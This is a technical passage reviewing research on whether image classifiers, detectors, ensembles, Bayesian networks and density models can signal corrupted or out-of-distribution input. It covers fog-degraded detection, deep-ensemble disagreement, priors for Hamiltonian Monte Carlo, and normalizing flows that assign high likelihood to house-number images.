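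Older studies instead reconstructed the image from a layer's features. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) summarizes them as showing that shallow layers preserve photographic detail, while deeper layers preserve increasingly invariant content. It cautions that the reconstructions also reflect assumptions built into the decoder about what natural images look like.

None of these results shows that augmentation is the cause. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They trained linear probes on the final features of 47 encoders to identify how an image had been processed. CLIP-type encoders, which learn by matching images with captions, preserved a lot of this information. Some of the probes identified which of six JPEG settings had been used with over 80% accuracy, compared with 17%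 for guessing. Encoders that learn from images alone, with heavy augmentation, generally preserved the least.

The researchers then trained a CLIP-type model with and without random blurring, color changes and conversion to gray. The augmented version retained much less information about how images had been processed, which is good evidence that invariance training removes this information. Other factors also matter, because SigLIP, another model trained on captions, retains less information about JPEG compression even though its training didn't use heavy augmentation. The processing changes tested were also mild, often too slight for a person to see, so severe fog might leave a trace even in an augmented network.

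A network's final features can carry a trace of how an image was taken without that trace acting as a warning. Ramos and colleagues had encoders match a photograph to another of the same scene taken with a different type of camera. An encoder with near-perfect results could fall below 85% when all the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the first photograph. Information about the camera had affected the encoder's answer, but nothing in the output showed that it had.

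### The detector that finds nothing

An object detector scores many candidate boxes and reports only those above a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it reports a pedestrian whose box scores 0.8 in clear air, but drops the box if fog lowers the score to 0.4. The low score was a sign of trouble, but the detector discards it with the box, so the output is the same as for an empty road.

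*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested a drone detector in simulated fog. The detector's score fell from 0.492 at the lowest fog setting to 0.114 at the highest, with the steepest losses in light fog. It missed drones that had faded into the background because its confidence in them fell below the threshold. The boxes it still reported overlapped the true position by about 0.75 on average at every fog level (1 is a perfect match), so anyone who checked only those boxes would have found little wrong.

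*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found the same pattern of errors. The share of real targets that the detector found fell much more sharply than the share of its reports that were correct, though its boxes also became less accurate in severe fog. *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026) reports that, in fog, a search-and-rescue drone's detector had a confidence of 0.28 to 0.63 at the closest range and zero in all but one case at medium and far range.

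Detectors also miss objects in ordinary photographs. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) ran the YOLOv8 detector on 2,693 COCO photographs containing 10,777 people, and it found 64.3% of them. They then tested three out-of-distribution (OOD) methods, which use the detector's internal features to reject unusual images. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the detector found 65% to 66% of the people in the remaining images, so these methods caught very few of the misses.

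Comparing the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, raised the figure to 84.5%. The improvement comes from rejecting difficult images, since the detector finds no more people than before. The comparison with the three OOD methods also favors the new method, because Zimmermann and colleagues trained only the new one on examples of missed people. In photographs of rain, snow and fog, it led the best of the three by only 71.4% to 68.3%.

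### When confidence falls

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something that seems to contradict the ReLU theorem. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often drift toward one constant prediction, whatever the input shows. The constant is close to the best prediction for a network that has to ignore its input:

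$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here the y_i are the N training labels and 𝓛 is the training loss. For a classifier, this optimal constant solution is the frequency of each label in the training data, so ten equally common classes get 10% each. A network that estimates ages would give the average age with a wide margin of error. The drift appeared across eight datasets, including corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and with three training losses. It occurred in both convolutional networks and a text transformer.

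Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers. The weights in each layer respond most strongly to the directions in feature space that training images use. Features from unfamiliar images lie partly outside those directions, so the signal weakens with each layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants that the layers add regardless of the input. When the researchers set the features near the end of the network to zero, the remaining output was close to the optimal constant.

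The two-label formula shows why this is compatible with the theorem. A gap of 4 gives 98% confidence. If only half the signal reaches the output, the gap falls to 2 and the confidence to 88%; if only a tenth does, the confidence falls to 60%. This is the earlier calculation with a scaling factor below one. Hein and colleagues let the input grow without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues studied inputs of limited size whose signal shrinks inside the network.

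Predictions don't always drift toward the constant. Digits altered to fool a classifier produced larger features than normal digits did, and predictions moved away from the constant. In the age-estimating network, blur moved predictions toward the constant, but impulse noise moved them away, and the estimated ages rose as the noise increased. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, confidence should tend to fall when damage removes the patterns a network responds to, and stay high when damage creates or imitates them. This rule is plausible, but Kang and colleagues say they can't yet predict when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

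Even when confidence does fall, it may fall less than accuracy, as it did in the tests on cloudy satellite images. This doesn't always make a network overconfident. Hekler and colleagues found that ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe corruption. The fall in confidence can also be too small to distinguish damaged images from clean ones. In the tests by Becker and colleagues, the best warning based on a detector's own confidence had an input-detection AUROC of 0.53 at the lowest severity and 0.78 at the highest.

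Whether the drift makes a system safer depends on what the constant prediction leads it to do. Kang and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and trained one network to predict the points for each option. With ten equally common labels, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so the network abstained more often as the images got noisier. A standard classifier with no abstain option kept naming its top label, however low its confidence.

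In a detector, the constant prediction may be misleading. Most locations in a training image contain no object, so the best prediction that ignores the image is probably "background" everywhere. Kang and colleagues didn't test detectors, but the same drift would make a detector output no objects, which is what the fog studies found.

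## Do ensembles and Bayesian networks notice bad input?

The confidence of a single network depends on one set of weights, although many other sets would fit the training images about as well. These alternatives give nearly the same answers on familiar images because the training labels constrain them. Their answers can differ more on an image unlike the training data, so disagreement could serve as a warning. Deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks both rely on this idea but find the alternatives in different ways.

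### The deep-ensemble procedure

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Choose a training loss that is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a network gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The usual loss for classifiers already qualifies.
2. Create several copies of a network with different random starting weights. Five is the recommended number.
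3. Train each copy separately on the full training set, shuffled into a different order each time.
4. For a new image, run every copy and average the probabilities for each label.

The members differ only in their starting weights and in how their training data is shuffled. Older ensemble methods also gave each member its own random sample of the data. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training images, and using one for each member made the results worse here.

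In tests by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, a single network mislabeled 22.2% of the ImageNet test images, an ensemble of five mislabeled 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten mislabeled 18.7%. The researchers also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. Larger ensembles spread their probabilities for the letters more evenly across the ten digits, which is the right response to a symbol that isn't a digit. The members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1, because they had all learned to associate vertical strokes with that digit.

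### Splitting total uncertainty into two parts

Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the labels. For a prediction p it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

It is zero when one label has all the probability, and 1 bit when two labels have half each. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction is the sum of two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)$$

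Here M is the number of members, p_m is the prediction of member m, and p̄ is the average prediction. The first part is the average entropy of the members' predictions, and the second is how much the members disagree. D_KL measures how far one prediction is from another and is zero when the two are identical. An example with two members and two labels shows how the split behaves.

| Outputs of the two members | Total entropy (bits) | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
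|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same averaged output, 50% for each label, so the ensemble's confidence is the same in both, but the amount of disagreement between members differs. In the top row, each member assigns a fairly high probability to a different label. In the middle row, both members assign similar probabilities to the two labels, so an alarm based only on disagreement would not go off. If the image in the bottom row is unreadable, the ensemble gives almost no warning, because both members make the same mistake with 99% confidence.

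An ensemble's averaged prediction is never more confident than its members are on average, and it is less confident only when the members differ. An ensemble therefore can't correct an error that all its members make in the same way.

Researchers usually interpret the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) explains that disagreement is read as epistemic because it estimates how much less uncertain the prediction would be if the correct weights were known. But disagreement can only reflect the alternatives in the ensemble.

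### Members that are wrong together

The members of a deep ensemble share their training images, architecture and loss, so if augmentation removes the traces of blur from one member's later features, it probably does so in all of them. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that the members disagree only because of random differences in training, which needn't resemble the differences between training and use.

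A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in training but not elsewhere, such as grass in photographs of cows. If every member of an ensemble relies on grass, they may all mislabel a cow on a beach. If some rely on the animal's shape instead, the members will disagree, and their disagreement will serve as a warning.

In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits into three groups (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9). In some versions of the task, the color of the whole image revealed the group, and in others a single colored pixel did. They then tested the ensembles on ordinary zeros, which were not in the training data.

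When the color of the whole image was a reliable clue, the ensemble members gave confident but conflicting answers to most of the zeros, so disagreement was close to its maximum. Without a shortcut, disagreement varied widely and few zeros produced a strong warning. With a colored pixel in every training image, the members began to agree again. The zeros were equally unfamiliar in all three cases, so the strength of the warning depended on incidental features of the training data.

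*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a more general loss of variety in ensembles of networks that process graphs (data made of linked points). Separately trained members made very similar predictions, and they still agreed under covariate shift, even as their errors grew. The ensemble improved the score for predicted probabilities by less than 3%. Disagreement made up a far larger share of the uncertainty in an earlier computer-vision study, so the problem may be smaller in image networks.

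### Does disagreement add anything?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether disagreement carries information that a single network lacks. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2$$

This measure splits in the same way as entropy, and its disagreement term is the variance between members. If two members output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each has an uncertainty of 0.18 and their average prediction has an uncertainty of 0.50, so the variance is the difference, 0.32.

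The variance also equals the amount by which averaging the members' predictions improves on their mean Brier score. If the first label is correct, the members' Brier scores, summed over both labels, are 0.02 and 1.62, with a mean of 0.82. The averaged prediction scores 0.50, which is better by 0.32. Disagreement therefore measures how much the ensemble gains from averaging, whether or not anything is wrong with the image.

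Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. They compared ordinary test images with shifted ones, including corrupted images and new photographs of the same classes. The members disagreed more on the shifted images, as earlier studies had found, but they were also individually less certain about them. When the members were equally uncertain about ordinary and shifted images, they disagreed nearly as much on both. Any remaining difference was at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

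An ensemble's disagreement therefore does signal shift, but it largely duplicates the signal from the members' own confidence. This is a serious objection to using disagreement as a separate alarm for bad input. The objection may not apply to unfamiliar objects, since all the shifted images belonged to classes the networks knew.

Their second test compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network. The two had the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a new set of similar photographs. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between their gains was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new photographs. Across a large collection of networks, ensembles did no better on shifted data than single networks that performed equally well on ordinary data.

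This is compatible with the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, even though doubling a network's filters there didn't reproduce an ensemble's advantage under heavy corruption. Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks of equal performance, and extra filters don't guarantee equal performance. They acknowledge that a single network that matches an ensemble can be hard to train, and they still recommend ensembles as a dependable way to improve predictions. Their evidence counts more against the common explanation of why ensembles help than against using them.

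### Ensembles and foundation models on real shifts

Much of the evidence on calibration under shift comes from synthetic corruption. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) instead trained 420 models on eight datasets with shifts that occur in practice. The shifts included changes of scanner in mammograms, stain in tissue samples, clinic in retinal photographs and location in wildlife photographs.

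Researchers built ensembles by picking three trained models at random. The ensembles were better calibrated than their members on both familiar and shifted images, whichever method the researchers used to adjust confidence.

Temperature scaling gave better calibration on shifted images when applied to each member before averaging, and better calibration on familiar images when applied to the averaged prediction. A likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence wherever members differ. If each member is calibrated on familiar images, the average will tend to be underconfident on them, and this same lowering of confidence offsets some of the overconfidence on shifted images. Temperature scaling after averaging removes the underconfidence, and the offset with it. Hekler and colleagues found the same kind of offset in single networks.

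Other results fit this explanation. Without later adjustment, networks trained with two penalties on high confidence had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on shifted images in seven of the eight datasets. But lower ECE on shifted images often came with higher ECE on familiar ones, so some of the improvement may come from lower confidence in general rather than a better response to the shift.

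Foundation models are large networks pretrained on broad data for others to adapt. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models such as CLIP and DINOv2 were clearly better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. A further test indicated that the gain came from pretraining, not model size. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall. These results are more encouraging than those for satellite images, although the researchers in the satellite-image work did not fine-tune their encoders.

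Roschewitz and colleagues added unrelated photographs of textures to the images used to adjust the confidence, about one for every ten. This improved the calibration of single models on shifted data, even for medical images that look nothing like the textures, but it often made the calibration of ensembles worse.

The study measured only ECE and the Brier score, so it doesn't show whether an ensemble's confidence could pick out the shifted images.

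### Averaging over many possible weights

A Bayesian neural network treats its weights as uncertain quantities. Its designer begins with a prior p(w), a probability distribution over the weights w that describes what is plausible before training. A common choice is a bell curve centered on zero for each weight. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data D to produce the posterior p(w | D), which gives more probability to weights that explain the training labels well. The prediction for a new image x is an average over all possible weights:

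$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

This is called Bayesian model averaging. As the training data grow, the posterior narrows and the plausible networks differ less. The networks should disagree on inputs where the data are consistent with several answers.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network of useful size. Researchers usually draw a number of weight settings, run the network with each and average the results, and the entropy split then works as it does for an ensemble. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, review the main ways of obtaining the settings:

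- **Monte Carlo dropout**, the dropout method in the 2019 benchmark, trains one network and draws each setting by switching off random units.
- **Variational inference** replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, typically a separate bell curve for each weight. Training adjusts the center and width of every curve, which doubles the number of values to learn.
- **Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)** moves step by step through the possible weights, so that over a long enough run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It is the most faithful of the three and by far the most expensive.

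The approximations that need less computation often give substantially different results from HMC. Monte Carlo dropout in particular can miss unfamiliar images. In the test with letters, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it remained confident about some of the letters. Valdenegro-Toro shows the same problem in a digit classifier, which assigns very low uncertainty to some pictures of clothing.

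The approximation could be causing these failures. Abe and colleagues offer some support for this possibility by showing that exact Bayesian inference does produce extra variance on unfamiliar data, even after controlling for noise. If the idea behind Bayesian averaging is right, HMC should handle damaged images better than approximate methods do.

### Weights that training leaves undetermined

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) report the opposite for accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a 20-layer ResNet with HMC was over five percentage points more accurate than the same network with ordinary training. On the most heavily pixelated images, the HMC network got 44% right, while the ordinary network got 69%.

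Their explanation begins with handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are black in every training image. A unit j in the first layer of a simple network computes

$$z_j = \phi\Bigl(\sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Bigr)$$

where x_i is the brightness of pixel i, w_ij is the weight attached to it, b_j is a constant and φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. If pixel i is always black, x_i is always zero and w_ij has no effect on any training prediction. The data provide no reason to prefer one value over another, so the posterior for that weight is identical to its prior. Every network drawn from the posterior has a random weight there.

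Ordinary training finds the single set of weights with the highest posterior density. A penalty on large weights acts as the prior and pushes unhelpful weights toward zero. The dark pixels therefore don't affect an ordinary network's output, even when they light up.

Suppose 100 pixels are always black in training and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. Damage then raises all 100 pixels to a brightness of 0.5. The sum of 100 independent random weights has a standard deviation of 1, so the unit receives an extra input of about 0.5 in either direction, which differs between sampled networks. With ordinary training, the extra input is close to zero.

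The argument applies to any fixed linear relation between pixels, not only to pixels that are always black, which are rare in photographs. If two neighboring pixels were always equal in training, the data would determine how the network responds to their sum but not to their difference. Noise makes the neighbors differ and so activates weights that training left undetermined. In convolutional networks, the relation has to hold within the small patches that the first layer processes.

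Izmailov and colleagues checked this by adding noise to images of digits along chosen directions. When the noise was along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, it seriously harmed the Bayesian network's performance but barely affected the ordinary network's. The two networks were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

The corruption results follow the same pattern. When fog was added to images of digits or their brightness was raised, a convolutional Bayesian network with one choice of prior did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. Bayesian networks came closest to the ensemble on digits that had been rotated, moved or stretched, changes that mostly preserve the relations between pixels. On photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian networks fell almost 20 percentage points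 behind both the ensemble and a single ordinary network.

On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian networks beat the ensemble on clean images but did worse than even a single ordinary network on most corruptions at severity four. They did especially badly on every type of noise. Artificially narrowing the posterior, a common adjustment, helped with some noise but made little difference on average.

Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is an ordinary network whose unused weights were pushed toward zero during training. Monte Carlo dropout also stays close to ordinary training. These approximations have a good record on corrupted inputs, perhaps partly because they fall short of full Bayesian averaging.

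The proposed remedy is a different prior for the first layer. It gives the weights w¹ of each unit a bell curve with covariance

$$\alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I$$

where Σ is the covariance of the training images, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. In directions where the images don't vary, Σ contributes nothing and the weights can spread only by the small amount that ε allows. If that reduced the standard deviation in the example from 0.1 to 0.001, the unwanted input would fall from 0.5 to 0.005.

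The new prior made Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles in most tests, with the largest gains on noise and on images from a different source. But on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, Bayesian averaging still did worse than an ordinary network. The convolutional network for digits did not improve much without a second prior, which limits the sum of the weights. HMC takes so much computation that researchers have tried all these remedies only on small networks.

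These figures measure accuracy and don't show how clearly the networks would warn of bad input. A network that loses accuracy could still give a good warning. The undetermined weights differ from one sampled network to the next, so light in the dark border should also make the networks' predictions disagree. The new prior would suppress that disagreement along with the errors. If a system can hand over to a person, some loss of accuracy might be acceptable in return for a clear warning.

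### Telling a network how noisy its input is

Sensors can sometimes report their own noise level, so the network would not have to infer it. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025) built networks with two inputs, one for the data and one for the noise in each value. A network that uses the second input properly should become less confident as the stated noise rises.

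They tried an ordinary network, Monte Carlo dropout, DropConnect (which switches off random weights instead of units), an ensemble of five networks, and Flipout, a form of variational inference. One task was to sort artificial points into two interlocking crescents, and the other was to classify the small gray pictures of clothing in Fashion-MNIST. They also tested DUQ, which measures distance to known classes, but only on the crescents.

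On the crescents, the networks were trained at a noise level of 0.2 and tested at levels from 0 to 2. Only the ensemble and Flipout became much less confident as the stated noise rose. The confidence of Dropout, DropConnect and DUQ barely changed. On the clothing pictures, with training at 0.1 and tests up to 0.3, again only the ensemble and Flipout responded, and the ensemble's confidence fell the most. Flipout was less accurate than the ensemble there (85.9% against 88.3%).

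Training on the crescents at five noise levels led most methods to ignore the stated noise and stay confident, although training on a range of levels might be expected to teach a network what that second input means.

The design of the experiment may explain much of this. Only the second input changed while the picture stayed clean, so the correct label was equally easy to find at every stated noise level. Training therefore couldn't teach a network to link stated noise with error, and ignoring the stated noise was not a mistake. The ensemble may have responded because the second input contained unfamiliar values, not because it had learned how noise affects a picture. A stronger test would add the stated amount of noise to the picture. Even so, the results show that a quality reading from a sensor doesn't automatically lower a network's confidence.

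### Methods that need only one pass

Running many networks on every image takes a lot of computation, so several methods are designed to get a similar warning from a single network. Evidential networks, for example, output an amount of evidence for each label, and a formula converts these amounts into label probabilities and an overall uncertainty. In the standard version, evidence of 98 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" gives "cat" a probability of 99%. With no evidence for either label, both get 50% and the uncertainty is at its maximum.

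The weakness is in how the network learns these amounts. A training label gives the right answer but not how much evidence the image contains, so ordinary training data doesn't train the network to output little evidence for fog it has never encountered. Some related methods add unfamiliar images to the training set to teach this, but that helps only if those images resemble the bad inputs that occur in use.

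Distance-aware methods compare an image's features with those of the training images. DUQ learns a central point for each class and uses the distance to the nearest one as its measure of uncertainty. Other methods estimate how dense the training images are near the new image in feature space, or replace the classification layer with a Gaussian process. Gillis and Trappenberg rate the best of these methods close to ensembles at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) input, with little more computation than a single network needs.

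The success of distance-based methods depends on the features they compare. If earlier layers have removed the traces of blur, a blurred image's features will be close to those of the training images, so its distance will look normal. Designers add constraints to keep the features sensitive to changes in the input, but DUQ still barely reacted to stated noise.

### What the warning costs

According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), the computation and memory an ensemble needs grow in proportion to its size, because each member must be trained separately, run on every image and stored with its own weights. The table compares the methods, using the sample counts from the experiments by Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich and by Izmailov and colleagues.

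| Method | Training runs | Passes per image | Stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 1 | 1 per weight |
| Evidential or distance-aware network | 1 | 1 | about 1 per weight |
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 per weight |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 25 to 100 | 1 per weight |
| Variational inference (Flipout) | 1, sometimes longer | 25 to 100 | 2 per weight |
| HMC | 1 very long run | up to 90 | up to 90 per weight |

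Monte Carlo dropout takes little compute to train but can be slower than an ensemble when making predictions. Applying dropout only to the last layers saves much of that time, because the earlier layers then run only once per input. HMC took several hours on eight processors even for the small networks that Izmailov and colleagues tested.

For a camera system, the extra forward passes usually matter more than the extra training. A network that needs 10 milliseconds per image can process 100 images a second, but an ensemble of five such networks on the same processor can process only 20. Five processors restore the speed, but *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that running members in parallel reduces only the waiting time, not the total computation or storage.

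There are ways to reduce the computation that ensembles need. Some ensembles share most of their weights between members, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest training one small network to imitate the ensemble. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) start from one trained network and need only a few more rounds of training to find a region of weights that work about as well. Networks drawn from such regions beat standard deep ensembles in accuracy and calibration under shift. This saves training time, but each sampled network must still process the input separately.

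Sharing layers can also weaken the warning, as it may have done in the satellite-image ensembles, whose members shared an entire encoder.

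## Is detecting unfamiliar data the same as detecting untrustworthy data?

Most research on out-of-distribution (OOD) input uses a detector that needs less computation than an ensemble. The detector computes a single score from the logits or last features of one trained classifier, without changing the classifier. It rejects any image whose score falls on the wrong side of a threshold, which an engineer might set so that 95% of ordinary images pass.

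### Four ways to score an image

In all four formulas below, a higher score means a more familiar image. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, which is the network's output confidence put to a new use:

$$s_{\mathrm{softmax}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

The energy score combines all the logits and skips the division that turns them into probabilities:

$$s_{\mathrm{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

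The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. For example, the logits 4, 1 and 0 give an energy score of 4.07, and 14, 11 and 10 give 14.07, but softmax gives both sets the same probabilities.

The other two scores use h(x), the list of features that enters the classification layer. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class average μ_c, adjusted for how much the features normally vary:

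$$s_{\mathrm{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here Σ is the covariance of the training features around their class averages. Suppose one feature typically varies by 1 within a class and another, unrelated to it, by 10. A gap of 5 in the first feature adds 25 to the squared distance, but the same gap in the second adds only 0.25.

The nearest-neighbor score does without class averages. It rescales each feature list to length one, written ĥ, and measures the distance to the k-th closest training image:

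$$s_{\mathrm{kNN}}(x) = -\,\lVert \hat h(x) - \hat h_{(k)} \rVert$$

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on common test sets. The table gives the AUROC of these four methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The "near" sets are harder. For CIFAR-10, they contain photographs of other objects, while the "far" sets contain digits, textures and scenery.

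| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

No method performed best on every dataset. ASH, which removes many of the network's late activations before scoring, reached 0.78 and 0.96 on ImageNet but only 0.75 and 0.78 on CIFAR-10, well below plain softmax. All these figures measure how well the methods detect semantic novelty. The images to be rejected were chosen because they show new kinds of things, not because they were damaged.

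### Density models and the house numbers

A classifier only learns to separate its classes, so training a second model on the images themselves seems a more direct way to detect unfamiliar ones. A density model assigns each image x a density p(x), also called its likelihood, and training raises the density of the training images. The density must add up to one over all possible images, so it can't be high everywhere, and a system could refuse any image whose density is low. Researchers had proposed such a filter by 1994.

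Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea with several kinds of density model, chiefly normalizing flows. A flow is a reversible network f that turns an image into a list of numbers z of the same length, which should look like draws from a standard bell curve. The density of the image follows exactly:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

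The first term is high when z is close to the center of the bell curve. The second is high when the flow stretches the space around x.

A flow trained on CIFAR-10, whose pictures show animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images. The test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, where lower means more likely, and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, which means the typical house number gets a density around 2^3300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A filter that rejected low-density images would therefore discard CIFAR-10 images before house numbers.

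The same thing happened with flows trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of density model. Averaging five flows changed almost nothing. The effect didn't occur in reverse, since a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to a difference in contrast. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. A one-dimensional example shows how lower variance can raise the average log density. Under a bell curve with variance 1, data with variance 1 get an average of −1.42, while data with the same center and a variance of 0.25 get −1.04, even though they fit the curve badly. For a simplified type of flow, the researchers derived that house numbers should get higher densities whatever the trained weights.

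They also made images grayer by moving every pixel toward the middle of its range, and this raised the likelihood. Images of one constant color had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. This is worrying for a camera monitor because fog reduces contrast in much the same way.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain how the flow's layers produce the effect. Each layer splits the image into visible pixels x_a and hidden pixels x_b, and changes only the hidden ones:

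$$y_b = \bigl(x_b + t(x_a)\bigr)\, e^{\,s(x_a)}$$

A small network computes t and s from the visible pixels. Large values of s raise the likelihood through the stretching term, but they also magnify y_b, and the bell curve penalizes large values of y_b. The layer can keep y_b small while s is large by making t cancel x_b, which means predicting the hidden pixels from the visible ones. It can multiply a prediction error of 0.1 by 10 before the result reaches 1, and an error of 0.01 by 100.

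Predicting a pixel from its neighbors is easy in any smooth image, whatever it shows, so a flow trained on clothing can also do it for digits. Kirichenko and colleagues found a second mechanism, in which an earlier layer copies information about one half of the image into the other. When they hid the top or bottom half, the later layers still reproduced the missing half of a digit almost perfectly, though the flow had been trained only on clothing.

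Blur makes neighboring pixels more alike, so by this account blurring a photograph should raise its likelihood and adding noise should lower it. A filter that rejects low-likelihood images might then catch a noisy sensor but miss an out-of-focus lens.

Normalizing flows detect unfamiliar data better when they model a classifier's features instead of pixels. Using features from a network trained on ImageNet, flows trained on faces or house numbers distinguished their training data from the other datasets with AUROCs near 1. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 reached only 0.73 when the unfamiliar data were house numbers.

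### Uncertain, distant and out-of-distribution

Li and colleagues argue that better scores won't solve the problem, because neither uncertainty nor feature distance measures whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD). A classifier's uncertainty measures how unsure it is about which of its known labels fits, and feature distance measures how unusual an image's features are in a network that learned only the features it needed to tell its own classes apart.

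The distinction matters because researchers often treat OOD detection as evidence that a network can recognize its own limits. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025), for example, presents better OOD detection as part of enabling networks to "know when they do not know".

Li and colleagues show the problem with using distance to detect unfamiliar data. They tested a ResNet-18 trained to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, which had 95% accuracy on those classes, by giving it images of dogs. Its training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537.

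To look for the same overlap in larger networks, Li and colleagues needed images that were new in content but not in style. They used the set from *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023), which contains 31,807 hand-checked photographs from 637 classes outside the standard 1,000, drawn from the same parent collection. They trained a linear classifier to separate the features of these images from those of ordinary ImageNet images. A real detector can't train on the images it must detect, so they treat this classifier's remaining error as irreducible. Measured as the shortfall from a perfect AUROC, that error was still above 5% for their largest network, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, which had trained on images from across the internet. "Irreducible" is a little strong, since a nonlinear detector could in principle separate images that a linear one can't.

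Much of the remaining error came from features unrelated to novelty. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the new images, and the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures, plants and animals.

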